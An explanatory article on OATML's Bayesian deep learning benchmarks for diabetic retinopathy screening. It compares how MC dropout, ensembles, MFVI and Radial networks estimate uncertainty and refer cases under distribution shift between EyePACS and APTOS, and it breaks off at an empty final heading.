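# OATML's benchmarks for uncertainty under distribution shift: diabetic retinopathy screening and autonomous driving

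## Uncertainty estimates and why they need testing under changed conditions

The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) published two benchmarks, in 2019 and 2020, for the uncertainty estimates of neural networks. A benchmark is a fixed task and scoring rule for comparing methods. An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to a prediction, and it ought to be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Both benchmarks test whether this holds on data unlike the network's training data. One uses photographs of the retina to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. The other, built with researchers at Berkeley, uses simulated driving. Yarin Gal heads the group, according to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* page.

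In medicine and driving, a person can often step in if something alerts them. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the retina benchmark, points out that without a usable uncertainty estimate, doctors cannot know whether to trust an automatic diagnosis, and passengers get no alert to take over the car. When a network misses a diseased eye, a doctor will look at the scan and probably catch the mistake if the uncertainty is high, but if it is low, nobody looks and the patient goes untreated. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), which rebuilt the benchmark, singles out confident false negatives as particularly dangerous for this reason. Two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many such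 errors they make.

Uncertainty is hard to estimate under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. This happens, for example, when a clinic buys a different camera or a car enters a kind of junction that was not in its training data. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-domain, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Researchers can still count errors on shifted data if the right answer is one the network can give, as with a retina photographed in another country, which is still either diseased or not. If no available answer is correct, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a letter, they can only check whether the uncertainty goes up.

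Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the part that arises from the inherent randomness of an event, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from a lack of knowledge. In retinal screening, a blurred photograph produces aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of further training will restore the missing detail. A type of camera absent from the training set produces epistemic uncertainty, which more images from that camera would reduce. (A second photograph of the same eye would get rid of the blur too, so the boundary already depends somewhat on what counts as more data.)

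### Four ways to produce an estimate

A deterministic network has one fixed set of weights and outputs a single probability of disease for each retina image. The simplest uncertainty estimate is how close that probability is to 0.5, which requires no extra computation. The output reflects only ambiguity between the classes the network learned, so Filos and colleagues treat it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty alone. The probability can be far from 0.5 even when the input is unfamiliar. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025; OOD means out-of-distribution) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that may confidently misclassify an airplane.

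Bayesian deep learning tries to fix this by keeping many plausible settings of the weights and averaging their predictions. These predictions are meant to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Computing the exact distribution over weights is infeasible for a network of useful size, so practical methods approximate it.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is the easiest method to adopt. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that a network trained this way can serve as an approximate Bayesian model if units are still switched off at random when it is in use. One then runs the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the outputs. Filos and colleagues used 100 passes per image. They used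 the same trained networks for their deterministic baseline, so any difference between the two comes from the sampling and not the training.

A deep ensemble consists of several ordinary networks, each trained separately on the same problem from a different random starting point. Its prediction is the average of their outputs. The ensemble does not define an explicit distribution over weights, and the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of networks.

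Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) learns a normal distribution for each weight, independent of all the others, where an ordinary network learns one value. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)],$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution over the weights $w$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $p(w)$ is a prior chosen beforehand. The first term rewards weights that fit the data; the second, a measure of distance between distributions, penalises straying from the prior. To make a prediction one draws several sets of weights from $q$ and averages the results. Each weight now needs a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of parameters. Filos and colleagues narrowed their MFVI network to compensate, so that it stayed within the same budget of about 2.5 million parameters as the other methods. That makes the comparison fair on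 size, though it leaves MFVI with a smaller underlying network.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tabulated what such methods cost. With $k$ for the number of passes or ensemble members, their figures come to this:

| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 1 pass | 1 set of weights |
| MC dropout | $k$ passes | 1 set of weights |
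| Deep ensemble | $k$ passes | $k$ sets of weights |
| MFVI | $k$ passes | 2 numbers per weight |

In their tests on small photographs, most of the benefit arrived by about $k = 5$, for all three of the averaging methods.

### Predictive entropy and its two parts

All three averaging methods produce a list of probabilities for each input, and something has to turn the list into one number. The retina benchmark uses predictive entropy. Write $p_t(c)$ for the probability that pass or member $t$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p(c)$ for the average over all $T$ of them. Then

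$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\log \bar p(c).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes the value runs from 0, when the averaged probability is 0 or 1, up to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when it is exactly 0.5. The same quantity splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t) + I.$$

The sum on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how uncertain the members' individual predictions are on average. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of weights. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. In the standard interpretation, expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty.

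Three models might give one scan disease probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The mean is 0.65, and its predictive entropy is about 0.65 nats, not far below the maximum. The individual predictions are less uncertain, with entropies of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.33, which average about 0.28. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.36, so more than half of the total entropy comes from disagreement between the models. If all three models gave 0.65 instead, the predictive entropy would be the same but the mutual information would be zero.

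Predictive entropy cannot separate these two scans because it depends only on the mean prediction, a fact that Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) use in their analysis of the split in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. In a two-class task the mean prediction is a single number, and the entropy falls steadily as that number moves away from 0.5. Disagreement between models therefore raises the entropy only if it pulls the mean toward 0.5. For example, three models that predict 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 disagree, but their mean is 0.86 and their predictive entropy is about 0.40 nats. Three models that all predict 0.80 have a higher entropy of 0.50 nats, so a system that sends the most uncertain scans to a doctor would send the unanimous case first.

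Band and colleagues chose total uncertainty deliberately, because either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong diagnosis. But this choice limits what a Bayesian method can contribute to a two-class screening task. A deterministic network also ranks cases by how far their predicted probability is from 0.5, so an averaging method can do better only if its averaged probabilities put the cases in a better order.

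Recent work disputes whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts of total uncertainty measure what their names suggest. The Oxford paper *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that this two-way division is too simple and that mutual information can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proved that "epistemic" cannot in general mean both mutual information and whatever more training data removes. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. However, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also cites defenders of the distinction, who blame the current mathematics rather than the idea.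 The retina benchmark ranks scans by total uncertainty, so the dispute does not affect its scores, though it does affect explanations of those scores in terms of "epistemic uncertainty".

### AUC, calibration and referral

Three measures recur in this literature, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 50%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability a network outputs leaves it unchanged, even though a patient with a 90% risk now appears to have a 45% risk.

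Calibration measures how well confidence values match actual accuracy, so about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a useless model can score perfectly. If a fifth of patients have the disease, a model that outputs 20% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 50%.

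Referral comes closest to how a clinic would use the estimate. The evaluator ranks the cases by uncertainty, refers the most uncertain ones to a human, up to a chosen share called the referral rate, and scores the model on the rest. For example, a model might get 10 of 100 scans wrong, and a doctor might have time to review 20. If the 20 most uncertain scans include 8 of the errors, accuracy on the remaining 80 rises from 90% to 97.5%. Referring 20 scans at random would leave it at about 90%. If the model is confident in all 10 errors, none of them are referred, and accuracy on the remaining scans drops to 87.5%, so referral makes the automatic part of the system worse. AUC over all 100 scans can't reveal this problem because it doesn't take the uncertainty estimate into account. Band and colleagues later observed this failure on real scans.

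### How researchers tested these methods before 2019

Little of the earlier testing resembled conditions in a clinic or on a road. The standard tests for new Bayesian methods used small regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, on subjects such as Boston house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. According to Filos and colleagues, these datasets had between 4 and 16 input columns and often only a few hundred or a few thousand rows, and the typical network had a single layer of 50 hidden units. Researchers reported root mean square error, which measures how far off the predictions are, and log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model gave to the true values.

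The UCI tests scored uncertainty through log-likelihood, but they did not test whether a method could handle large datasets, and no decision depended on its estimates. A method could therefore rank near the top even if it could not scale. Filos and colleagues give Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling weights, as an example. They suspected that years of tuning on the same few datasets had fitted the methods' uncertainty estimates to those datasets, and the ranking they got on eye scans differed from the UCI ranking.

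Ovadia and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, had addressed a related gap earlier in 2019. They measured how the accuracy and calibration of classifiers of images, text and online advertising data changed as the test data moved further from the training data. They distorted photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared deterministic networks, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, a form of MFVI, and temperature scaling, a correction that takes little computation and rescales a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out in-domain data.

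Uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. Good calibration on in-domain data did not reliably carry over to shifted data. The clearest example was temperature scaling, which worked well on ordinary test data but lost much of its advantage under shift. On the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 test sets, expected calibration error was at least 0.29 for the deterministic network, 0.18 with temperature scaling, 0.17 with MC dropout and 0.11 with the ensemble. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the uncertainty estimates worse under shift.

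Ensembles performed best on most measures. Extra capacity does not seem to explain this, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong distortion. MFVI did best on handwritten digits under heavy shift, but the researchers struggled to make it work on larger datasets, which seems to support the complaint about small tests. Even the ensembles were still far from reliable. On DNA sequences from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions that the best method made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

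## The 2019 diabetic retinopathy benchmark

Leibig, Allken and colleagues were the first to simulate the referral of uncertain retina scans, in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017). They trained a network with dropout on photographs from a 2015 Kaggle machine learning competition. For each test photograph, they drew repeated predictions with MC dropout and used the mean as the diagnosis and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. They simulated referral by leaving the most uncertain photographs out of the scoring. For moderate or worse retinopathy, AUC was 92.7% on all the photographs and 95.6% after referring 30%. On Messidor, a French collection not used for training, it rose from 95.5% to 97.8%.

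Referral based on the network's ordinary output, with dropout switched off, helped less. At referral rates up to about 30%, it did worse than random referral for detecting mild disease.

The uncertainty from MC dropout partly matched what a doctor would find difficult. Nearly 20% of the photographs with an uncertainty above 0.2 came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the rest. But the uncertainty was a poor detector of unfamiliar images. The Messidor photographs had a lower average uncertainty than the Kaggle test photographs, and uncertainty did not clearly separate pictures of everyday objects from the Kaggle retinas.

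### Data, networks and scoring

Filos and colleagues turned this simulation into a benchmark, adding more methods and a deliberate distribution shift. They kept the Kaggle photographs, which come from the United States and which later papers usually call EyePACS. The dataset has 35,126 training images, a fifth of which they set aside for validation, and 53,576 test images. Specialists had graded each image from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). Filos and colleagues reduced the five grades to two, counting 0 and 1 as healthy and 2 to 4 as diseased. Only 19.2% of the test images are diseased. Many of the photographs have camera artefacts, and Leibig and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% are ungradable by British standards.

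To test the same networks under distribution shift, the researchers used APTOS 2019, a set of photographs from India. Both the equipment and the population differ from those in the Kaggle data, so a drop in performance cannot be attributed to either one alone.

All the networks were variants of VGG, a standard image-recognition design, at the 2.5-million-parameter budget. Filos and colleagues tuned each method separately and trained nine models per method from random starting weights, each with a different random seed. Besides the methods already described, they tested an ensemble of MC dropout networks and a control that referred photographs at random. They measured AUC and accuracy on the retained cases.

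Because diseased eyes are rare, Filos and colleagues weighted each class in the loss by the inverse of its frequency. A network that fitted this weighted loss perfectly would output 0.5 for a scan whose true risk of disease was about 20%, so the outputs are not calibrated probabilities. Scans with about that risk would count as the most uncertain and go to the doctor first. That may well suit a screening clinic, where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

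### Results with and without referral

The table gives AUC in per cent, with standard errors, for all cases and for the half that each method was most certain about.

| Method | Kaggle, all | Kaggle, 50% retained | APTOS, all | APTOS, 50% retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout ensemble | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 88.1 ± 1.2 | 77.2 ± 1.1 | 82.3 ± 1.2 |
| MC dropout | 82.1 ± 0.9 | 87.8 ± 1.1 | 74.0 ± 0.4 | 79.9 ± 0.3 |
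| Deep ensemble | 81.8 ± 1.1 | 87.2 ± 0.9 | 76.2 ± 0.9 | 80.8 ± 0.7 |
| MFVI | 82.1 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 1.1 | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.1 |
| Deterministic | 82.0 ± 1.0 | 84.9 ± 1.1 | 73.8 ± 0.4 | 76.3 ± 0.5 |
| Random referral | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 81.8 ± 1.2 | 74.4 ± 0.9 | 74.1 ± 1.2 |

The cleanest comparison is between MC dropout and the deterministic baseline, because both use the same trained weights. They tie on the Kaggle photographs when no cases are referred. When half are referred, MC dropout leads by 2.9 points of AUC and 5.2 points of accuracy (91.3% against 86.1%). At a referral rate of 30%, MC dropout has an AUC of 85.2%, while the deterministic network's 82.3% is hardly better than the 82.0% from random referral. The advantage also holds on APTOS. For these networks, averaging 100 passes clearly improved the choice of cases to refer.

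It is less clear why. Filos and colleagues credit epistemic uncertainty. But the AUC on all photographs barely changed, so averaging did not put the cases in a better order of risk overall. Referral also depends on how far the probabilities of healthy and diseased cases lie from 0.5. Suppose that a single pass gives two scans probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, so that the second is the more uncertain. If averaging turns these into 0.35 and 0.8, the order of risk is the same, but now the first scan goes to the doctor first. A simple correction that shifted all the deterministic outputs up or down might therefore recover part of the benefit, and the 2019 comparison had no such baseline. (Temperature scaling would not work, because it preserves the ranking by distance from 0.5.)

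Some evidence also suggests that the deterministic baseline was weaker than it had to be. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022) trained a deterministic network with strong regularisation, meaning penalties that discourage overfitting. Referring half of the EyePACS cases raised its AUC by 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 points for their MC dropout network.

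The ranking among the four averaging methods is much less certain than their advantage over the baseline. On the Kaggle data, the best and worst differ by only 1.5 points of AUC at 50% retained, and each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. The methods are somewhat easier to separate by accuracy, which is 92.4% for the MC dropout ensemble and 88.1% for MFVI. On APTOS, MFVI is 2.1 points of AUC behind MC dropout. That gap is many times the standard errors there, though some of these look suspiciously small, and one in the full results is 0.0. Overall, there is decent evidence that MFVI did worse than the other three methods, but little about how those three rank.

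Moving to APTOS lowered every method's AUC by about 5 to 8 points before any referral. Referral still helped almost as much as on the Kaggle data. It added 5.9 points for MC dropout (5.7 on Kaggle) and 5.1 for the MC dropout ensemble (5.6 on Kaggle), but only 3.3 for MFVI (4.5 on Kaggle). In this study, the shift harmed the diagnoses far more than the ranking by uncertainty, but later studies with stronger networks found that referral can lower AUC on APTOS.

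The networks themselves were not good at the task. A program that always answered "healthy" would be right 80.8% of the time, because 80.8% of the Kaggle test images are healthy. Without referral, the trained models were right between 84.2% and 85.3% of the time. The margin may be small partly because the class weights push a network towards more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cases. After referral, the baseline is no longer fixed, because the share of diseased eyes among the retained cases changes.

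AUC, which avoids the problem of class balance, gives the same impression. Jaskari and colleagues compared earlier results on the Kaggle data. Without referral, the best 2019 model reached 82.5%, against 92.7% for the 2017 network of Leibig and colleagues. Even with half of its cases referred to a doctor, the 2019 model reached only 88.1%, still below the 2017 network's result on all cases. The 2017 network had about 21 million parameters, so size probably explains some of the difference, and the lack of pretraining may also contribute. The comparison between methods remains valid because they all had the same disadvantages. But a weak network makes many errors that referral can remove, so a ranking of methods on weak networks may not hold for networks a clinic would consider using.

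### Does UCI favour the wrong methods?

Filos and colleagues criticized the UCI tests largely on the grounds that MFVI beats MC dropout on UCI but does worse than MC dropout on eye scans. The evidence that MFVI does better on UCI is poor.

They took the UCI ranking from *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016), which compared 16 model variants on ten datasets by log-likelihood and averaged their ranks. MFVI had an average rank of 7.50 and MC dropout 12.10, where lower is better. However, that MFVI network had two hidden layers, while the dropout network had one. With one layer, MFVI averaged 9.00, and an older version of MFVI, also with one layer, came last at 15.10. Bui and colleagues copied the MC dropout scores from Gal and Ghahramani's original paper rather than running the method themselves.

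Those scores came from networks that had trained for only 40 passes through the data. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained the same kind of network for 4,000 passes and tuned its dropout rate and assumed noise level. Its log-likelihood rose from −1.99 to −1.21 on a building energy-efficiency dataset and from −1.55 to −1.25 on a yacht dataset. Several newer methods had reportedly beaten MC dropout, but their inventors had trained them to convergence and compared them, directly or through other papers, with baselines from the short runs. With equal training, MC dropout matched or beat most of them.

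The UCI results that Filos and colleagues report contradict their own account of UCI. The results cover MC dropout, MFVI and deep ensembles on nine datasets, and MFVI has the worst log-likelihood on seven. On these figures, MFVI is the weakest of the three on UCI, as it is on the eye scans.

These figures do not rank the methods reliably either. Filos and colleagues credit the MC dropout and MFVI columns to Mukhoti and colleagues, who did not report MFVI. The dropout averages match the old 40-pass results, not the improved ones. The MFVI column is identical to one in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) by Farquhar, Osborne and Gal, who had tried only two learning rates and three batch sizes. On the power plant dataset, this MFVI network has the same root mean square error as MC dropout, 4.02, but a log-likelihood of −7.54 against −2.80. Its predictions were about as accurate, so its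 lower log-likelihood must come from the spread it assigned to them. The one-layer MFVI network of Bui and colleagues scored −2.66 on the same dataset, which would have made MFVI the best of the three methods instead of by far the worst.

Two criticisms of UCI still hold. The first is that its rankings depend so heavily on training time and on who implemented a method that they are weak evidence about the methods themselves. The same concern applies to any benchmark, including one based on eye scans, unless someone tunes all the baselines with equal care. The second is the complaint about scale. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo ranked well in the study by Bui and colleagues, but they could not run it on their largest dataset, and on one with 45,730 rows, tuning alone took three days.

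### The released code and a changed ranking

OATML released the benchmark as an open-source Python library. It downloads and prepares the images, includes a script with tuned settings for each baseline, and computes the referral scores, so a researcher can test a new method without medical expertise. The leaderboard ranks methods by AUC at 50% retained on the Kaggle data, where the four averaging methods are too close to separate. OATML's *BDL Benchmarks* page lists three other benchmarks, on street scenes, galaxies and Fishyscapes (a test of whether a model notices unexpected objects on the road). All three are labelled "pre-alpha", while the retina task had reached "alpha". The repository dates from June 2019, and Ecosyste.ms' *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks* page dates the last change to March 2023.

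Work on the same photographs soon produced a different ranking. Farquhar and Gal, both co-authors of the 2019 benchmark, wanted to know with Osborne why MFVI does badly in large networks. Their explanation begins with a fact about normal distributions in many dimensions. To draw a set of weights for one layer, MFVI computes

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

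where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ hold the learned mean and spread of each weight and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. If the layer has $D$ weights, the length of $\varepsilon$ is almost always close to $\sqrt{D}$. With a million weights and equal spreads, a typical draw therefore lies about $1{,}000\,\sigma$ from the mean, even though the density is highest at the mean itself. Nearly all the probability sits in a thin shell, which Farquhar and colleagues call a soap bubble.

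Two draws from this shell are also far from each other, so successive training steps use very different networks and the gradient of the data-fitting term becomes noisy. In a layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined, the noise rose sharply once $\sigma$ passed about 0.3. The penalty for departing from the prior is not noisy in this way, and with a standard normal prior it pulls $\sigma$ towards 1. The optimiser then reduces the penalty at the expense of the fit. In one of their runs, accuracy on the training data began to fall after about 150 passes through the data.

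Their remedy changes one factor:

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert}\, r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Dividing by the length of $\varepsilon$ leaves only a random direction, and $r$ sets the distance. A typical draw now lies about $\sigma$ from the mean regardless of the layer's size. They called the result a Radial Bayesian neural network and tested it on the Kaggle photographs with a network of about 15 million parameters, six times as many as the 2019 models had.

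| Method | AUC, all cases | AUC, 30% referred |
|---|---|---|
| MFVI | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| MC dropout | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| MFVI with adjustments | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Radial | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Radial ensemble of 3 | 94.5% | 98.1% |

Plain MFVI failed almost completely, though it had matched the other methods before referral in the 2019 benchmark. The soap bubble problem may have been milder there because the network was smaller. The adjusted version beat MC dropout, reversing the 2019 order. The adjustments are to train the means first, start the spreads at almost zero and stop training early, before the spreads can grow. Farquhar and colleagues object that this approximates a deterministic network and so has little claim to be Bayesian inference. If they are right, a network whose weights hardly vary can still produce good referrals, which makes it harder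 to attribute such gains to faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

These results are also a better argument for large benchmarks than Bui's ranking is. Radial networks and MFVI score nearly the same on most of the UCI datasets, because the soap bubble does little harm in a network with 50 hidden units. On the eye scans, their AUCs differ by 30 points. Radial networks were also easier to tune. Farquhar and colleagues tried 86 random configurations on a smaller version of the task, and 44% gave good results with the Radial method, compared with 11% with MFVI.

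The new ranking is not directly comparable with the old one. Farquhar and colleagues split the photographs differently, with 10,000 test images, and ranked cases by mutual information, whereas the benchmark uses predictive entropy. Their standard errors, mostly below 0.1 points, come from resampling the test images and do not include variation between training runs. The 2019 benchmark's nine models per method were meant to capture that variation. In a note added in 2021, Farquhar and colleagues reported that Radial networks had not done quite as well in a more recent benchmark, which used a slightly different version of the data.

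## The 2021 retina benchmark and later retests

The 2019 benchmark tested weak networks on a single shift. OATML and Google Research rebuilt it as RETINA, which Band and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. They replaced the old network with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition design with about ten times as many parameters, and added a second kind of shift. They also tested more methods, including Radial networks, function-space variational inference (FSVI), which puts the prior on a network's outputs rather than its weights, and the rank-1 method, which keeps one fixed weight matrix per layer and rescales its rows and columns by random amounts.

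Earlier papers had often compared an ensemble of ordinary networks with a single Bayesian one, so Band and colleagues built a three-network ensemble for every method. They tried more than 400 configurations, with at least 32 for each method on each task. For their main results, they chose among these by AUC on in-domain validation photographs. The single-network results average six training runs.

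### Severity Shift

One task imitates a clinic with few advanced cases to train on. The networks train only on EyePACS photographs graded 0 to 2, so every diseased eye in training has moderate retinopathy. They then classify 3,524 photographs of the two most advanced grades. All of these photographs show diseased eyes, so AUC is undefined and accuracy is the share that the network classifies as diseased.

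Referral works for the severe cases. MC dropout recognises 86.4% of them without referral and practically 100% when it refers about half of them. The deterministic network starts at 74.4% and reaches the same level at a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher.

Band and colleagues present this as evidence that epistemic uncertainty can improve reliability, but uncertainty estimates from the other methods did not help in the same way.

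At 50% referral the deep ensemble was right on 89.8% of the retained cases, MFVI on 86.7% and Radial networks on 59.3%, all below the deterministic network's 93.2%. MC dropout was also ahead before any referral, when it recognised more severe cases. In 2019 MC dropout and the deterministic baseline used the same trained weights, but in RETINA they were separately tuned networks, so part of the gap may come from training with dropout and not from the uncertainty estimate.

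### Country Shift

The benchmark's most important result came from the other task, in which models are trained on the American EyePACS photographs and tested on 2,929 Indian ones from APTOS. The table gives AUC and accuracy on APTOS, in per cent, at three referral rates.

| Method | AUC, none referred | AUC, 50% | AUC, 70% | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
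| Deterministic | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| MC dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| MFVI | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

On EyePACS, referring 70% of cases raised the deterministic network's AUC from 87.4% to 94.9%, but on APTOS it lowered the AUC from 92.2% almost to chance. MC dropout and the deep ensemble did little better. MFVI had no such drop, although it had been one of the weakest methods on EyePACS.

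Without referral, every method had a higher AUC, the usual measure, on APTOS than on EyePACS. Britain's National Health Service asks an automated system to catch at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the MC dropout variants met that standard on EyePACS, but nearly all the methods met it on APTOS. A clinic that checked only these figures would have approved networks whose uncertainty estimates had failed.

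Other figures in the paper's appendix do contain a warning. Negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.29 on EyePACS to 1.07 on APTOS for MC dropout. This measure is not a reliable warning, though, because the Radial network's value on APTOS was only 0.70 and its AUC still fell to 66.4% at 70% referral.

The networks' uncertainty also failed to identify unfamiliar photographs. Band and colleagues used predictive entropy to tell APTOS photographs from EyePACS ones, which should give an AUC well above 50% if predictions are more uncertain on unfamiliar images. The deterministic network and MC dropout both scored 37.6%, so their predictions tended to be more certain on the Indian APTOS photographs. MFVI scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing. Leibig and colleagues had seen the same tendency on French photographs in 2017, but referral still worked there.

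Band and colleagues resampled APTOS to match the proportions of disease grades in EyePACS, but AUC at high referral rates remained far below the in-domain level, so a different mix of grades does not explain the failure. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the cameras and the patients, and perhaps in the labels.

### How accuracy can rise while AUC falls

An invented example shows how the same referrals can raise accuracy and lower AUC. Of 100 scans, 40 are diseased, about the proportion in APTOS. Four diseased scans score lower than every healthy one, so the network classifies them as healthy with high confidence. Twelve healthy scans score just above 0.5 and are false alarms. The other 36 diseased scans have the highest scores.

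Now refer the 50 most uncertain scans. These are the 12 false alarms, 28 of the correctly flagged diseased scans and 10 healthy ones.

| | All 100 scans | 50 retained scans |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, correctly flagged | 36 | 8 |
| Diseased, missed | 4 | 4 |
| Healthy, correctly cleared | 48 | 38 |
| Healthy, false alarm | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 92% |
| AUC | 90% | 67% |

Accuracy rises because the doctor takes all the false alarms. AUC compares diseased scans with healthy ones. Each flagged diseased scan outranks every healthy scan and each missed one outranks none, so AUC equals the share of diseased scans that were flagged, which is 36/40 before referral and 8/12 after. If the doctor also took the last eight flagged scans, AUC would fall to zero, but accuracy would still be about 90%.

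In this example, four patients are missed both before and after referral. The doctor reads half the scans and finds none of these patients, whereas 50 scans chosen at random would include two of them on average. Band and colleagues describe the APTOS estimates as no better than random referral, but most of them were worse. Random referral would have left the deterministic network's AUC near 92%.

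AUC can also fall without distribution shift. In the Severity Shift task, referring half of the in-domain photographs lowered the deep ensemble's AUC from 85.1% to 82.0%, while its accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.3%. Once referral has removed most of the correctly flagged cases, a few confident misses strongly affect the AUC. The size of the drop on APTOS is therefore better evidence of shift than the fact that AUC fell. Wrong labels could have the same effect as confident misses, and Band and colleagues say that some labels in these datasets are incorrect. Specialists could check how much this matters by regrading the photographs labeled diseased that the networks confidently called healthy.

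### Does MFVI solve the problem?

MFVI's success on APTOS looks fragile. Band and colleagues repeated their tuning with 733 APTOS photographs added to the validation data, using them only to choose settings and not to train the networks. Averaged over all referral rates, AUC on APTOS rose from 79.7% to 86.1% for MC dropout and from 77.7% to 91.7% for Radial networks, but fell from 88.7% to 84.3% for MFVI. Radial networks moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top of the single networks, but their in-domain average dropped by about 6 points.

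Jaskari and colleagues provide a more independent check. They trained networks on EyePACS, where even their worst had a higher AUC than the best in RETINA, and tested them on photographs from four countries. The Finnish photographs came from a hospital district's routine work rather than a public benchmark. The table shows AUC in per cent before and after referring half of the cases.

| Test photographs | Deterministic | MC dropout | MFVI |
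|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (United States) | 95.0 → 97.4 | 95.7 → 98.4 | 94.8 → 97.6 |
| Finnish hospital data | 93.9 → 96.4 | 94.4 → 97.3 | 93.4 → 96.8 |
| Messidor-2 (France) | 95.9 → 99.1 | 96.9 → 99.7 | 96.7 → 99.4 |
| APTOS (India) | 95.5 → 88.8 | 95.2 → 86.2 | 95.6 → 85.2 |

All ten of their methods lost AUC on APTOS, and MFVI lost more than 10 points. The retest therefore replicated the failure on APTOS, but not the earlier finding that MFVI avoided it. Among the single networks, the strongly regularised deterministic one lost the least AUC.

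The gains on the Finnish and French photographs show that referral can still work in a new country with new cameras. But it can fail when the training and test datasets are swapped. When Jaskari and colleagues trained on the Finnish data and tested on EyePACS, referring half of the cases lowered the deep ensemble's AUC from 89.1% to 86.5%. The same kind of ensemble improved from 94.9% to 99.3% on the French photographs. A clinic could not predict from these results whether referral would help without labelled photographs of its own.

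The benefit of referral by predictive entropy also depended on the task. It had helped with the two-class task, but when Jaskari and colleagues trained networks to assign all five grades of retinopathy, it made the results on the Finnish data less robust. They obtained better in-domain results with a measure that estimates the expected penalty for a wrong grade, with larger penalties for confusing distant grades than neighbouring ones.

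### Newer networks, and which uncertainty to use

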